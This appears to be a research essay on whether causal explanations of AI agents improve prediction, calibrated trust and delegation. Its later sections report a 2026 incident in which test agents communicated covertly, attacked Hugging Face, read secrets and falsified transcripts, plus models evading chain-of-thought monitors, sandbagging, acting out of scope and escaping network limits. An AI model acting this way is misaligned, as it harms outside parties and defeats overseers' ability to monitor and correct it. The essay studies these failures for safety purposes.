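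Lumbroso audited ten falsifiers that agents and people had written in real use and found the same fault in all of them. The writers gave the consequences of being wrong, such as a week of extra work, but not what would show that the choice was wrong. Knowing the consequences doesn't tell the reader when the agent would choose differently. A second reader could catch this fault as soon as someone writes the record, before anyone runs a test.

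Lumbroso wants the delegator to give the agent reasons too. An agent that gets an order without its purpose can't tell when departing from the wording would serve that purpose and when it would defeat it. In one of Lumbroso's projects, agents were told that the text in an app's design was too small because users had to be able to read the screen at a glance. The agents could apply this reason to later screens the correction hadn't mentioned. If the engineer tells her agent that she wants few errors because errors lose sales, it has some reason to think about the shopping baskets before it restarts the server.

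The methods differ in how much of the delegator's time they take. Someone has to draw Madumal and colleagues' graph, but can then use it for every decision in the same task. Verma and Srivastava's module does its own questioning and could repeat it whenever a developer replaces the agent's underlying model. Decision records take time to write and read, though Lumbroso proposes running the reconstruction test on only a sample of them.

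## Do causal explanations improve trust and delegation?

Suppose the agent that looks after the online shop's server begins to explain itself. Before each restart, it tells the engineer that the load is high and that a restart should bring the errors down, then waits for her approval. The explanation could help in four ways, which studies often merge:

- **Prediction:** she can better tell what the agent will do next, or would do in other circumstances.
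- **Reported trust:** she says she trusts the agent more.
- **Calibrated trust:** she approves more of the restarts that help and refuses more of those that don't.
- **Joint results:** the website works better for the time she spends, or she makes better choices about what to delegate.

An explanation can improve some of these without the others. Suppose that 80 of every 100 proposed restarts are good ideas, and that she approves 70% of the good ones and 70% of the bad ones. She makes the right decision 62 times (56 approvals and 6 refusals). If explanations persuade her to approve 90% of each, she is right 74 times. The explanations have increased her trust and improved her results, but she is no better at spotting a bad restart. She would be right 80 times if she approved everything without reading it.

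### Predicting the agent

The clearest evidence that causal explanations help with prediction comes from the StarCraft II study by Madumal and colleagues, though their 2019 agent is very different from one built on a language model. They split 120 Mechanical Turk participants evenly into four groups. One group only watched clips of the game. The other three could also ask why the agent did or didn't do something, and each got a different kind of answer: a variable that the action was likely to increase, a causal explanation, or a more detailed causal explanation.

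All the participants then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action. They got two points for a correct prediction, one for "I don't know" and none for a wrong one, so someone who always answered "I don't know" would score 8 out of 16.

| Explanation | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 8.5 |
| Relevant variable | 9.0 |
| Causal | 10.9 |
| Detailed causal | 10.2 |

People who got the simpler causal explanations did significantly better than those who got none and those who got only a relevant variable. They scored 2.4 points higher than the group without explanations, equivalent to a little more than one extra correct prediction out of eight. The detailed explanations were not significantly better than either baseline, so there is no sign that more detail helped. In half the clips, the agent did something new that participants could work out only by combining causal links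 from earlier examples. Participants did slightly worse on these clips, which matters for delegation because delegators mostly need to predict what an agent will do in situations they haven't seen.

The causal model also suited StarCraft II unusually well. Madumal and colleagues tested how often such models could predict an agent's next action in six environments. The best version was right about 95% of the time in StarCraft II but only 57% of the time for a simulated walking robot. People who learned about the robot from that model would probably predict its actions badly, however clear the explanations were.

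Counterfactual explanations can also help people predict what a system will do, at least when the system is simple, according to earlier research cited in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). In one of the cited experiments, by Celar and Byrne, an algorithm judged whether someone had drunk too much to drive. People were more satisfied to hear that three units of alcohol would have left the person below the limit than that five units had put them above it. The counterfactual also gives them more information about the rule, because anyone who knows that the person was over the limit with five units can work out that the limit lies between three and five. An agent with hundreds of inputs has no single limit that people could work out this way.

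### Saying that one trusts the agent

Madumal and colleagues expected people who understood the agent better to trust it more. But the groups did not differ significantly in how confident they were in the agent, or in how predictable, reliable and safe they found it. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more interaction with an agent before they trust it, or that their agent was "simply not a trustworthy Starcraft II player". If it did play poorly, participants were right not to trust it more.

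On a five-point scale, people rated the causal explanations 0.7 to 1.0 points higher than the relevant-variable ones for completeness, detail and satisfaction. But they didn't feel that they understood the agent significantly better, even though their predictions were better, so asking people whether they understand an agent is a poor substitute for testing them.

Reported trust did rise slightly in the evaluation of CEMA, the method that explains self-driving cars by simulating what else could have happened. In 2023 Gyevnar and colleagues showed 200 people animated videos of four traffic scenes and asked them to rate explanations of the car's actions. Some explanations came from CEMA, and the rest were the best of a set that other people had written. On average, participants rated CEMA's explanations at least as highly as the human ones. Half of the participants answered questions about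 trust before they saw any explanations and half answered afterwards. Those who answered afterwards gave trust ratings that were higher by 0.11.

This isn't good evidence that CEMA itself raised trust, because everyone in the second half had read a mixture of CEMA's explanations and human ones. The study also can't show whether more trust was warranted, since nobody rode in the car or had to decide when to take over. Several participants said they would prefer a more cautious driver. In one scene, CEMA explained that the car hadn't stopped to give way because stopping would have made the journey longer. A passenger who cares more about caution than speed could reasonably trust the car less after hearing this.

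Gyevnar (2024) acknowledges in *Building Trustworthy Human-Centric Autonomous Systems Via Explanations* that his work on CEMA had not sufficiently addressed calibrated trust, and he leaves that to future work.

In the 2025 study, 54 participants wrote explanations of what a car did in various traffic scenes, and 382 others rated them. Some explanations were about the car's purpose, some were about what had influenced it, and some were counterfactual, describing changes to the scene that would have made it act differently. Raters slightly preferred explanations of purpose and influence to counterfactual ones. The best predictor of a high rating was how much an explanation said about the car's goals, and it made no difference whether the writers thought a human or a computer was driving. Longer explanations also got higher ratings.

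The measure of trust was how much the raters agreed that an explanation "lets me judge when I should trust and not trust the self-driving car". The kind of explanation made little difference to their answers. These answers are only opinions about calibrated trust, because nobody tested whether the raters could judge when to trust the car.

People can like an explanation of purpose even when it does little to help them catch mistakes. The server agent restarts the server to reduce errors whether or not the load causes them, so it can truthfully give the same purpose for a useful restart and a useless one.

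### Accepting right and wrong advice alike

Experiments can measure calibrated trust only if the system is sometimes wrong. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, and answer logic questions from a law school admission test. The advice came from programs built on RoBERTa, an early language model, which the researchers had trained to choose between answers. So that people had a chance to improve on the programs' accuracy, the researchers chose examples on which the programs were about as accurate as people working alone. The advice was right for 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions.

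Each group had about 100 people. Everyone who got advice saw how confident the program was, and some groups also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was a set of highlighted words or phrases. For the logic questions, it was a short argument the researchers prepared, because they found no program that could write a reasonable one.

On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the advice was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. On the book reviews, however, people who saw the explanation were about 5% more accurate when the advice was wrong than people who saw only the program's confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the program's mistakes on those reviews were obvious to most people, who then learned to rely on it less. Participants found out after every answer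 whether they had been right, which would have helped them learn this, whereas a delegator often finds out much later, if at all.

Better explanations didn't solve the problem either. For beer reviews, 53% of participants said phrases chosen by a researcher helped them, compared with 38% for the program's own highlights, but the researcher's phrases didn't make participants significantly more accurate.

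Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that people relied too much on a newer kind of system. In August 2024 they gave 308 American adults answers to factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They used GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, to write the explanations, but presented the answers as the work of a system called Theta. Participants didn't know that half the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

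| What came with the answer | People agreed when it was right | People agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

Without an explanation or sources, people agreed more often with wrong answers than with right ones, because Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people get wrong. Whether the answer was right or wrong, an explanation made people more likely to agree with it and more confident in their own final answer. Explanations also made people less curious. Among those who were given a wrong answer, 65% wanted to ask a follow-up question with neither an explanation nor sources, but only 28% did with an explanation.

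These explanations gave facts in support of an answer, not what caused the system to produce it. Kim and colleagues got the explanations for the wrong answers by asking the model why those answers were correct. A language model can evidently write a persuasive explanation for either a right or a wrong answer, so a persuasive explanation is almost no evidence that an answer is right.

### What lets a reader tell good advice from bad

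A reader can use an explanation to catch errors only if something in it tends to be different when the advice is wrong, and the reader is able to notice. The rule for updating odds makes this precise:

odds that the advice is right, after seeing a cue = odds before × (how often the cue comes with right advice ÷ how often it comes with wrong advice).

If a cue is equally common with both, the ratio is 1 and the reader has learned nothing.

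An experiment with two kinds of explanation shows what a useful cue can look like. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people, most with experience of machine learning, to guess either whether someone earned more than $50,000 or, from a short biography, what someone's profession was. The participants received advice from random forests, an older kind of model that combines many decision trees. For half the cases, the explanation showed how much each feature or word had counted towards the advice. For the other half, it showed the two most similar cases from the model's training data, with the model's prediction and the true answer for each.

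People working without advice were right about 61% of the time on incomes and 60% on professions. Feature-based explanations did not change this significantly (61% and 64%). People shown similar cases were right 71% of the time on both tasks. When the advice was wrong, feature-based explanations made people less accurate than they had been alone, but similar cases did not. Chen and colleagues call these numbers exploratory because the sample was small.

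The similar cases helped mostly because they sometimes exposed the model's mistakes. Adding up the decisions from both tasks gives:

| How the model did on the two similar cases | Advice was right | Advice was wrong | Times people got the answer right despite wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on both | 93 | 33 | 9 |
| Right on one | 37 | 22 | 5 |
| Wrong on both | 0 | 23 | 20 |

Overall, the advice was right in 62.5% of these decisions. When the model had got both similar cases wrong, its advice was never right, and people nearly always found the right answer. When it had got only one right, its advice was right 63% of the time, so people learned almost nothing new from that result. The cue also missed many errors. In 33 decisions, the model was right about both similar cases but wrong about the case people were deciding, and they seldom noticed.

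Participants also used what they knew about the world. One correctly rejected the prediction "teacher" because the biography mentioned sophisticated art venues, as did the two similar biographies, which were of professors. With feature-based explanations, people sometimes gave up a correct first impression because the explanation seemed sensible or because they couldn't understand it. One participant complained that the highlighted words made them "think less".

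Two other cues helped in Kim and colleagues' experiment. One was self-contradiction in the explanation. For example, one explanation claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million out of 430 million. When the explanation for a wrong answer contradicted itself, 30% of people got the question right, compared with 17% when it was consistent. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so anyone who noticed one had good reason to reject the answer. But only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers had this flaw, and it arose by accident, so those three questions may have differed in other ways too. Relying on contradictions would be unwise, since better models may make fewer of them and still sometimes be wrong.

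Sources are a more dependable cue because the reader can compare the answer with something the model didn't write. The links in this experiment led to real pages that were mostly accurate, which isn't always true of a chatbot's sources. Even so, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked one. When the model's answer was wrong, participants who clicked answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Part of this gap may exist because more careful people click more.

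Lumbroso cites these three studies to argue for decision records that a third party can test. This is a reasonable lesson, although none of the studies tried such records.

The engineer could also borrow the idea of similar cases. When the agent attributed a restart to high load, it could show her the two most similar hours in which it had restarted the server, along with what it had expected and what happened. She could then see whether its causal belief had held up. These cases would be of little help with a new kind of fault that no past hour resembled.

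### Doing better than the agent alone

Whether explanations improve joint results depends on whether the comparison is with the person or program working alone, or with people who get the program's advice without an explanation. When Bansal and colleagues tested people on beer reviews, participants were right 82% of the time alone, and the program was right 84% of the time. With the program's advice and its confidence, participants were right 89% of the time. When they also got an explanation, they were right 88% of the time, so the explanation brought no further improvement.

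One reason may be that the confidence score was already a useful cue. The program got seven of the 25 reviews on which it was least confident wrong, but only one of the other 25. Bansal and colleagues also tried explanations that argued for both answers when the program was unsure. People then agreed less with the doubtful advice, but they weren't significantly more accurate than with the confidence score alone, perhaps because they still had to find the right answer themselves.

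A delegator should also compare what a person and an agent achieve together with what the agent achieves alone. Bansal and colleagues reviewed earlier studies in which explained advice had made people more accurate, and found that the AI alone would usually have done better still. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with an AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Explanations can look successful in such a study even though handing over the task would have been the best choice.

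Kim and colleagues' results show how much the value of explanations depends on the system's accuracy. Their system was right half the time, and people did best, at 53%, when they saw sources without an explanation. If the system had been right 90% of the time and people had agreed with its right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the study, they would have done best with both explanations and sources. Even then, they would have been right only 74% of the time, compared with 90% if they had accepted every answer. In practice, people would probably learn to agree more often with such a system. But people who read explanations can lose more accuracy by rejecting correct answers than they gain by catching errors.

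The useful cues also took time to use, which is consistent with the effort claim. People who clicked on a source spent 2.1 minutes on a question, compared with 1.1 minutes for those who had sources but didn't click.

In all these advice experiments, people decided every case themselves with the explanation in front of them. A delegator wants to understand the agent well enough to leave it alone with most cases. The prediction test with the StarCraft agent is closer to delegation, because participants had to apply what they had learned to new clips. But they didn't choose which tasks to give the agent, so the test can't show whether better predictions lead to better delegation.

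### Explanations from language-model agents

None of these experiments gave people causal explanations from a language-model agent and then measured what they delegated to it. The case that shared causal understanding improves delegation to such agents therefore rests on results from a game-playing program, simulated cars, small classifiers and a chatbot that answered factual questions. *CausalXRL* (2026) also uses a game, presenting explanations of an agent that plays MicroRTS, a simple strategy game. Eight experienced players could move through a game with a slider and inspect the causal model for each moment. Interviews and observations of eight players can show how people use such a tool, but not how much it changes what they would delegate.

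The older results could understate or overstate how useful explanations from language-model agents are. Users can ask these agents follow-up questions, which most participants in the older studies couldn't do, and this might expose a weak reason. But these agents can also produce a fluent explanation for almost anything, and in Kim and colleagues' experiment, fluent explanations led people to accept wrong answers.

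To test this directly, experimenters could give the server's engineers an agent that proposes restarts and other repairs, some of them based on a false causal belief. One group would get no explanations, another would get causal explanations along with the results of similar past repairs, and a third would get equally long and fluent explanations with nothing to check. The experimenters would ask the engineers what the agent would do in new situations and how much they trusted it, and count the good and bad repairs they approved. They would then let the engineers choose which repairs the agent could make alone the following week, and record how well the website ran and how much time the engineers spent on it. Without the third group, the experimenters couldn't tell whether the causal content had helped or whether people had simply liked getting an explanation.

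## When does understanding fail to give control?

Suppose causal explanations do work with language-model agents, and the engineer now understands the agent that looks after her server. She could still lose control of it. The agent might restart the server for a reason that its explanation leaves out, or give a true explanation that she can't follow. The developer might replace the underlying model overnight, so that what she learned no longer applies. Or she might see what is about to go wrong but be unable to stop it in time.

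Understanding gives control only if it meets four conditions:

- The explanation is faithful, which means that it reports what in fact determined the agent's action.
- A person can grasp it.
- It stays true when the model, the task or the surrounding agents change.
- The person who grasps it has the authority and the time to act on it.

In July 2026 OpenAI lost control of a large group of its own agents, and the records they left are evidence on all four.

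### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could hack, with some safeguards turned down. It meant each agent to work in isolation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the agents' behavior for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describes how about 1,200 agents found a way to message one another. Around 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly hoping to learn how their tests were scored.

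Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems. No person had told them to do this. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

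### Reasons the agent leaves out

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This text can leave out what actually determined the model's action, even when it reads like an explanation. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, describes this problem.

AI companies also use the chain of thought to catch misbehaviour, which is less demanding than using it to explain an action fully. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, which defines monitorability as how far the model's reasoning reveals its misbehaviour. If an agent states in its reasoning that it is leaving its assigned task, a monitor can detect this even if the rest of the reasoning doesn't reliably explain why.

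OpenAI's *Safety overview*, released with Astra on 3 September 2026, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without detection and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI's model card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

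OpenAI replies that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking reasoning. It also reports that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour.

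The flags are weaker evidence than they seem if the monitor that raises them depends on the model's reasoning. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an older model misbehaves in 200 of every 10,000 tasks and its reasoning reveals the misbehaviour 90% of the time. The monitor catches 180 cases and misses 20. A newer model misbehaves in only 100 of every 10,000 tasks, but its reasoning reveals this only 60% of the time, so the monitor catches 60 cases and misses 40, twice as many as before. A falling count of flags alone therefore can't show whether misbehaviour has become rarer or just harder to see. OpenAI's claim also rests on a separate set of alignment tests.

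The July attack supports a more optimistic view of chains of thought. Wijk and colleagues read many passages in which agents wrote plainly that the attack was outside their task, and found only rare, weak signs of agents reasoning about how to hide from people. Anyone reading those passages at the time would have known something was wrong.

It's uncertain how long people will be able to monitor models by reading their reasoning. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile". Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' alarm at Astra's use of looped Transformers, a design that can let a model do more of its computing without writing anything down. They worried less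 about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning.

OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought. Auditors can run experiments on behaviour, such as sending an agent two messages that differ in one fact, without relying on the agent to report its reasons. But these experiments depend on the agent behaving in the test as it would in real use, and a model that can deliberately underperform without being detected might not do so.

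A delegator also needs to know what the agent did, which is usually easier to establish than why. Even this was a problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version, which OpenAI shelved in late September 2026, before its planned October release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose the actions it had taken. A log that the agent can't alter would expose a false report, but Wijk and colleagues estimate that in the July attack agents falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases they found were small experiments and easy to spot, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones.

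### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

An agent could also explain itself faithfully in terms that no human understands. If it becomes much better than people at a task, it may rely on concepts that people don't have. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can learn such concepts from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human.

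Schut and colleagues looked for patterns inside AlphaZero's network that distinguished the plans it chose from worse ones it had considered. They kept a pattern only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because they were not distinctive enough of AlphaZero's games compared with human games, which left less than 2% of the original candidates.

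Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first tried to solve chess puzzles based on the surviving concepts. Next they studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, without any explanation in words. Finally they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts:

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
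| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two.

One of the puzzles shows the difficulty they faced. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward to provoke a pawn advance that would drive it away but expose the enemy king. A few moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop. Players normally avoid that exchange, and it would have lost AlphaZero the game if the pawn hadn't advanced.

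Schut and colleagues call their result a proof of concept. Their study had only four participants and no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. The grandmasters may have done better partly because the lesson led them to look for strange moves, or because the later puzzles happened to be easier. Still, the result is evidence that people can learn some of what a superhuman system knows.

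The experiment is less encouraging for ordinary delegators. The pupils were among the best chess players in the world and spent a long time on each puzzle, yet they still missed more than half of the new ones. The experiment also counted AlphaZero's move as the right answer, so it measured how well people learned to agree with the machine. Someone who wants control has to notice when the machine is wrong, but people who merely find an explanation convincing often accept wrong advice along with right.

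A delegator may not need to understand an agent's best ideas, as with AlphaGo's surprising move, if she can tell whether the agent stayed within the limits she cares about. But this is much easier to check for a few moves than for millions of actions.

### Too much to read

An expert could have understood almost any single step of the July attack, but the quantity of material made it difficult to investigate. The agents sent over 70,000 messages and files, often in a dense shorthand. The investigators had six days at OpenAI to study about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and used roughly $400,000 in computing credits.

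These analysts were often unreliable. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding label, and the analyst didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst, asked to review the case, suggested that the first had, if anything, overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the submission.

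GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, so Wijk and colleagues couldn't rule out that it misled them. They noticed no lies but aren't confident they would have caught any. People who use one agent to understand another must decide how far to trust the interpreter, so they face the original problem of delegation again. *Intelligent AI Delegation* similarly warns that explanations may not be reliable or scalable enough to establish trust in what an AI system can do.

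Without the AI analysts, the investigators could not have studied the attack in the time available. The investigators could check some of the analysts' work by hand and trace messages back to the agents that wrote them. They say they understand this incident less well than simpler ones, but they established its main events and motives within weeks.

### A true account that goes out of date

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies four kinds of misbehaviour that contributed to the attack: the agents cheated to get higher scores, persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without authorization, and took on one another's goals. The last two require more than one agent, so an engineer who had studied only one agent could have understood it well and still failed to predict the attack.

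Agents influenced one another's behaviour. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour listed helping peers as a motive for 21 of them, and an assignment or division of labour as a motive for 25. The investigators didn't check these counts carefully. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing the test so that others could learn something. Someone who believed each agent only wanted to pass its own test would have predicted the opposite.

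Peer pressure also restrained an agent. It considered emailing a stranger for access to some data, but wasn't sure this was acceptable and asked the group. Another agent objected, and the first one dropped the idea. Both the objection and the decision to drop the idea came from agents, not people, so OpenAI had no more control over the restraint than over the attack.

The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the attack. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that the agents discussed with one another. Watching agents work on only the other 700 would have given a misleading idea of what they do when they get stuck.

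Changing the model can be just as disruptive. OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope, but Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found the reverse in simulated hacking tests. Astra completed an unauthorized attack on software that others depend on in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, so the results don't predict how often the released product would do this. But they show that which of two models better keeps to a delegator's limits may depend on the kind of task.

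GPT-6.1 Astra got worse at staying within scope. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it was more likely to carry on without asking and sometimes used outside tools when this could be unsafe. It had also become less prone to "laziness", or stopping before a task was finished. OpenAI says that balancing persistence and restraint is difficult, and plans to investigate what caused the regression. Until it finds the cause, nobody can say whether reducing laziness made the model worse at staying within scope.

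When agents pass work to one another, a delegator has to understand the whole chain. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) takes its title from a 1984 lecture by the computer scientist Ken Thompson, who pointed out that anyone who runs a program also depends on the tools that built it. In the paper's example, a mistaken assumption in a software plan does little harm while agents are still discussing the plan. Once another agent has written code based on that assumption, later agents treat it as settled. The argument is conceptual, and V and colleagues have not yet tested it.

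*Intelligent AI Delegation* describes how agents can pass a small misunderstanding down a chain of delegation. People who accept an authority follow some range of its instructions without much thought, and an AI agent does much the same with any request that its safety training doesn't rule out. If each agent had a 95% chance of passing on the delegator's intention correctly, and errors were independent, the intention would be passed on correctly through five handovers 77% of the time and through ten 60% of the time.

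Unlike a record of good behaviour, causal understanding can help developers predict the effect of a change, but only if their causal model includes the thing that changed. Few people would have included messages from other agents in a model of agents that were supposed to be alone. Developers can also repeat their tests whenever they change an AI model. OpenAI did this with GPT-6.1 Astra and found the regression before any customer could delegate a task to it.

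### The right person, in time

OpenAI had some of the understanding it needed about six weeks before the attack. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board and noticed that some agents had internet access they shouldn't have had. On 4 July the agents' activity brought down a service OpenAI used to supply them with software. The people who led the response blocked one route the agents had been using and rebuilt the service, but they did not know about the message board or realize what the communication meant. OpenAI therefore resumed the tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new board.

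The people with authority over the tests therefore lacked understanding, and the team that had seen the warning signs was apparently not in charge of the response. Hugging Face had the strongest reason to want the agents stopped, but it could only defend its own systems.

The attack began in earnest on 11 July, and OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. Investigators connected the agents to Hugging Face on 20 July. By then most of the agents had long since stopped. A large share of them had stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response.

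OpenAI was much faster in a separate incident on 20 September, described in Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. An agent in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.

A delay of two and a half hours might be acceptable with a slow agent, but it would have been a long time in July, when 53 agents posted 1,188 messages within three hours of the first message on the main board. OpenAI now wants safeguards that work as fast as the agents do. An automatic safeguard could stop an agent before anyone understands what it is doing, which would give control without understanding. People would still need to understand the safeguard well enough to know what it misses.

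Time is less of a constraint before release. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it had test results, weeks to consider them, and undisputed authority over the model. One decision affected every task that customers might have given the model, and nobody had to catch a bad action as it happened. But people who delegate tasks to a model don't have this authority. They can decline to use it or limit what it can access. Beyond that, they depend on a company that also wants to sell it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, acknowledged that any decision about safety involves a trade-off.

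### Knowing the limits and crossing them

All four conditions concern what people understand about the agent. The agent also has to understand what people want, but even an agent that understands this perfectly may not do it.

The instructions for ExploitGym stated how agents were allowed to solve each task. In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found that agents often recognized they were doing something nobody intended, and found none that concluded the attack on Hugging Face was part of its task. One agent wrote that the user had authorized work on the target server but not on Hugging Face's systems. Another noted that the attack was out of scope, then decided to continue because its task was impossible and other agents were doing it. These doubts rarely changed what the agents did, although one refused to take part and another avoided shutting down Hugging Face's machines.

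The UK institute saw something similar in Astra. In some simulations, testers told the model that anything they hadn't listed was out of bounds. It sometimes reasoned that an action was out of bounds but took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

The difference matters because it determines the remedy. If Andrew Bird's booking agent cancelled a stranger's place because it didn't realize he would object, he could solve the problem by telling it so. If it realized and cancelled the place anyway, telling it would probably achieve little, and he would need to limit what it could do or use another agent. A delegator can therefore roughly test which problem they have by stating the limit explicitly. An agent that is unsure what someone wants has a reason to ask, as in the off-switch game, but an agent that knows and has another aim does not.

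The test isn't conclusive because, as the institute noted, Astra's awareness of the simulation could have influenced its behaviour. A model that thinks nothing real is at stake may be right to call an attack harmless, and would be mistaken only if it thought the same about a real one. Agents may also lack an acceptable alternative. A search of all the July transcripts found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, but none in which an agent did so. Some apparently thought it wasn't their job, while others saw no way to contact anyone. OpenAI also mentions that agents with impossible tasks had no safe exit. A simple way to report a problem or give up might have changed what some of them did, even if their aims stayed the same.

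False beliefs also played a large part in the attack. The agents worked out early on how to produce answers that would earn a passing score. But they had read about the test and believed the scoring program would also check how they got each answer, so they didn't use this method. They broke into another company's systems because of a check that OpenAI's version of the test didn't have, and the break-in didn't improve their scores.

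If the agents had accurately understood what determined their scores, they would have lost their main motive for attacking Hugging Face. But they would then presumably have submitted the answers they weren't supposed to have and received full marks, which would have made their cheating less conspicuous. A delegator benefits from an agent's understanding of the world only to the extent that the agent uses it for her purposes, and she may find it harder to notice a problem with a well-informed agent's aims.

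A person's own understanding is still useful when the agent's aims differ from theirs. Understanding that GPT-6.1 Astra didn't stay within scope was not enough for OpenAI to make it do so, but OpenAI could keep the model from the public. Similarly, the engineer could withdraw her agent's permission to restart the server.

### Explaining an incident afterwards

Understanding what caused an incident after the damage is done gives no control over that damage, but it can still identify what to change. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI considered the July attack a failure of alignment as much as of security, and the company's technical report sets out a plan that covers containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response. If the company had blamed security alone, it might have built stronger barriers around its models without making the models less likely to test them.

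Such an account has to consider whether the attack would have happened if every task had been solvable, if the agents had had no way to communicate, or if the response team in July had known what others saw in May. Each of these changes would plausibly have prevented it. Removing impossible tasks would make the test safer but wouldn't help anyone who delegates real work, because people often ask for things that can't be done. Making sure that warnings reach whoever can stop the agents would help in almost any setting.

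The evidence for the deeper causes is mostly observational. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the limits of the test environment became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had rewarded this behaviour. The company says only that this "may have contributed". Testing this would require training similar models with and without those rewards and comparing them. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run even a simple experiment to see how the original model would have behaved under different conditions, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the attack. That was a sensible precaution, but it meant they had only records of what the model had done.

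Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the company's countermeasures would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigations to cover both, though it accepts that a full one could take weeks or months. By then the developer may have released another model. Narrower investigations could establish the basic facts sooner, so other companies could at least look for the same warning signs.

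OpenAI used part of its account of the July incident to make its monitors more reliable at detecting the behaviour seen then, and used those monitors to review earlier training. The agent in September escaped through a different gap, so knowing the causes of the first incident didn't prevent the second. Better monitoring may explain why the alarm took 15 minutes the second time instead of eight days, although one comparison between two very different incidents can't establish that.
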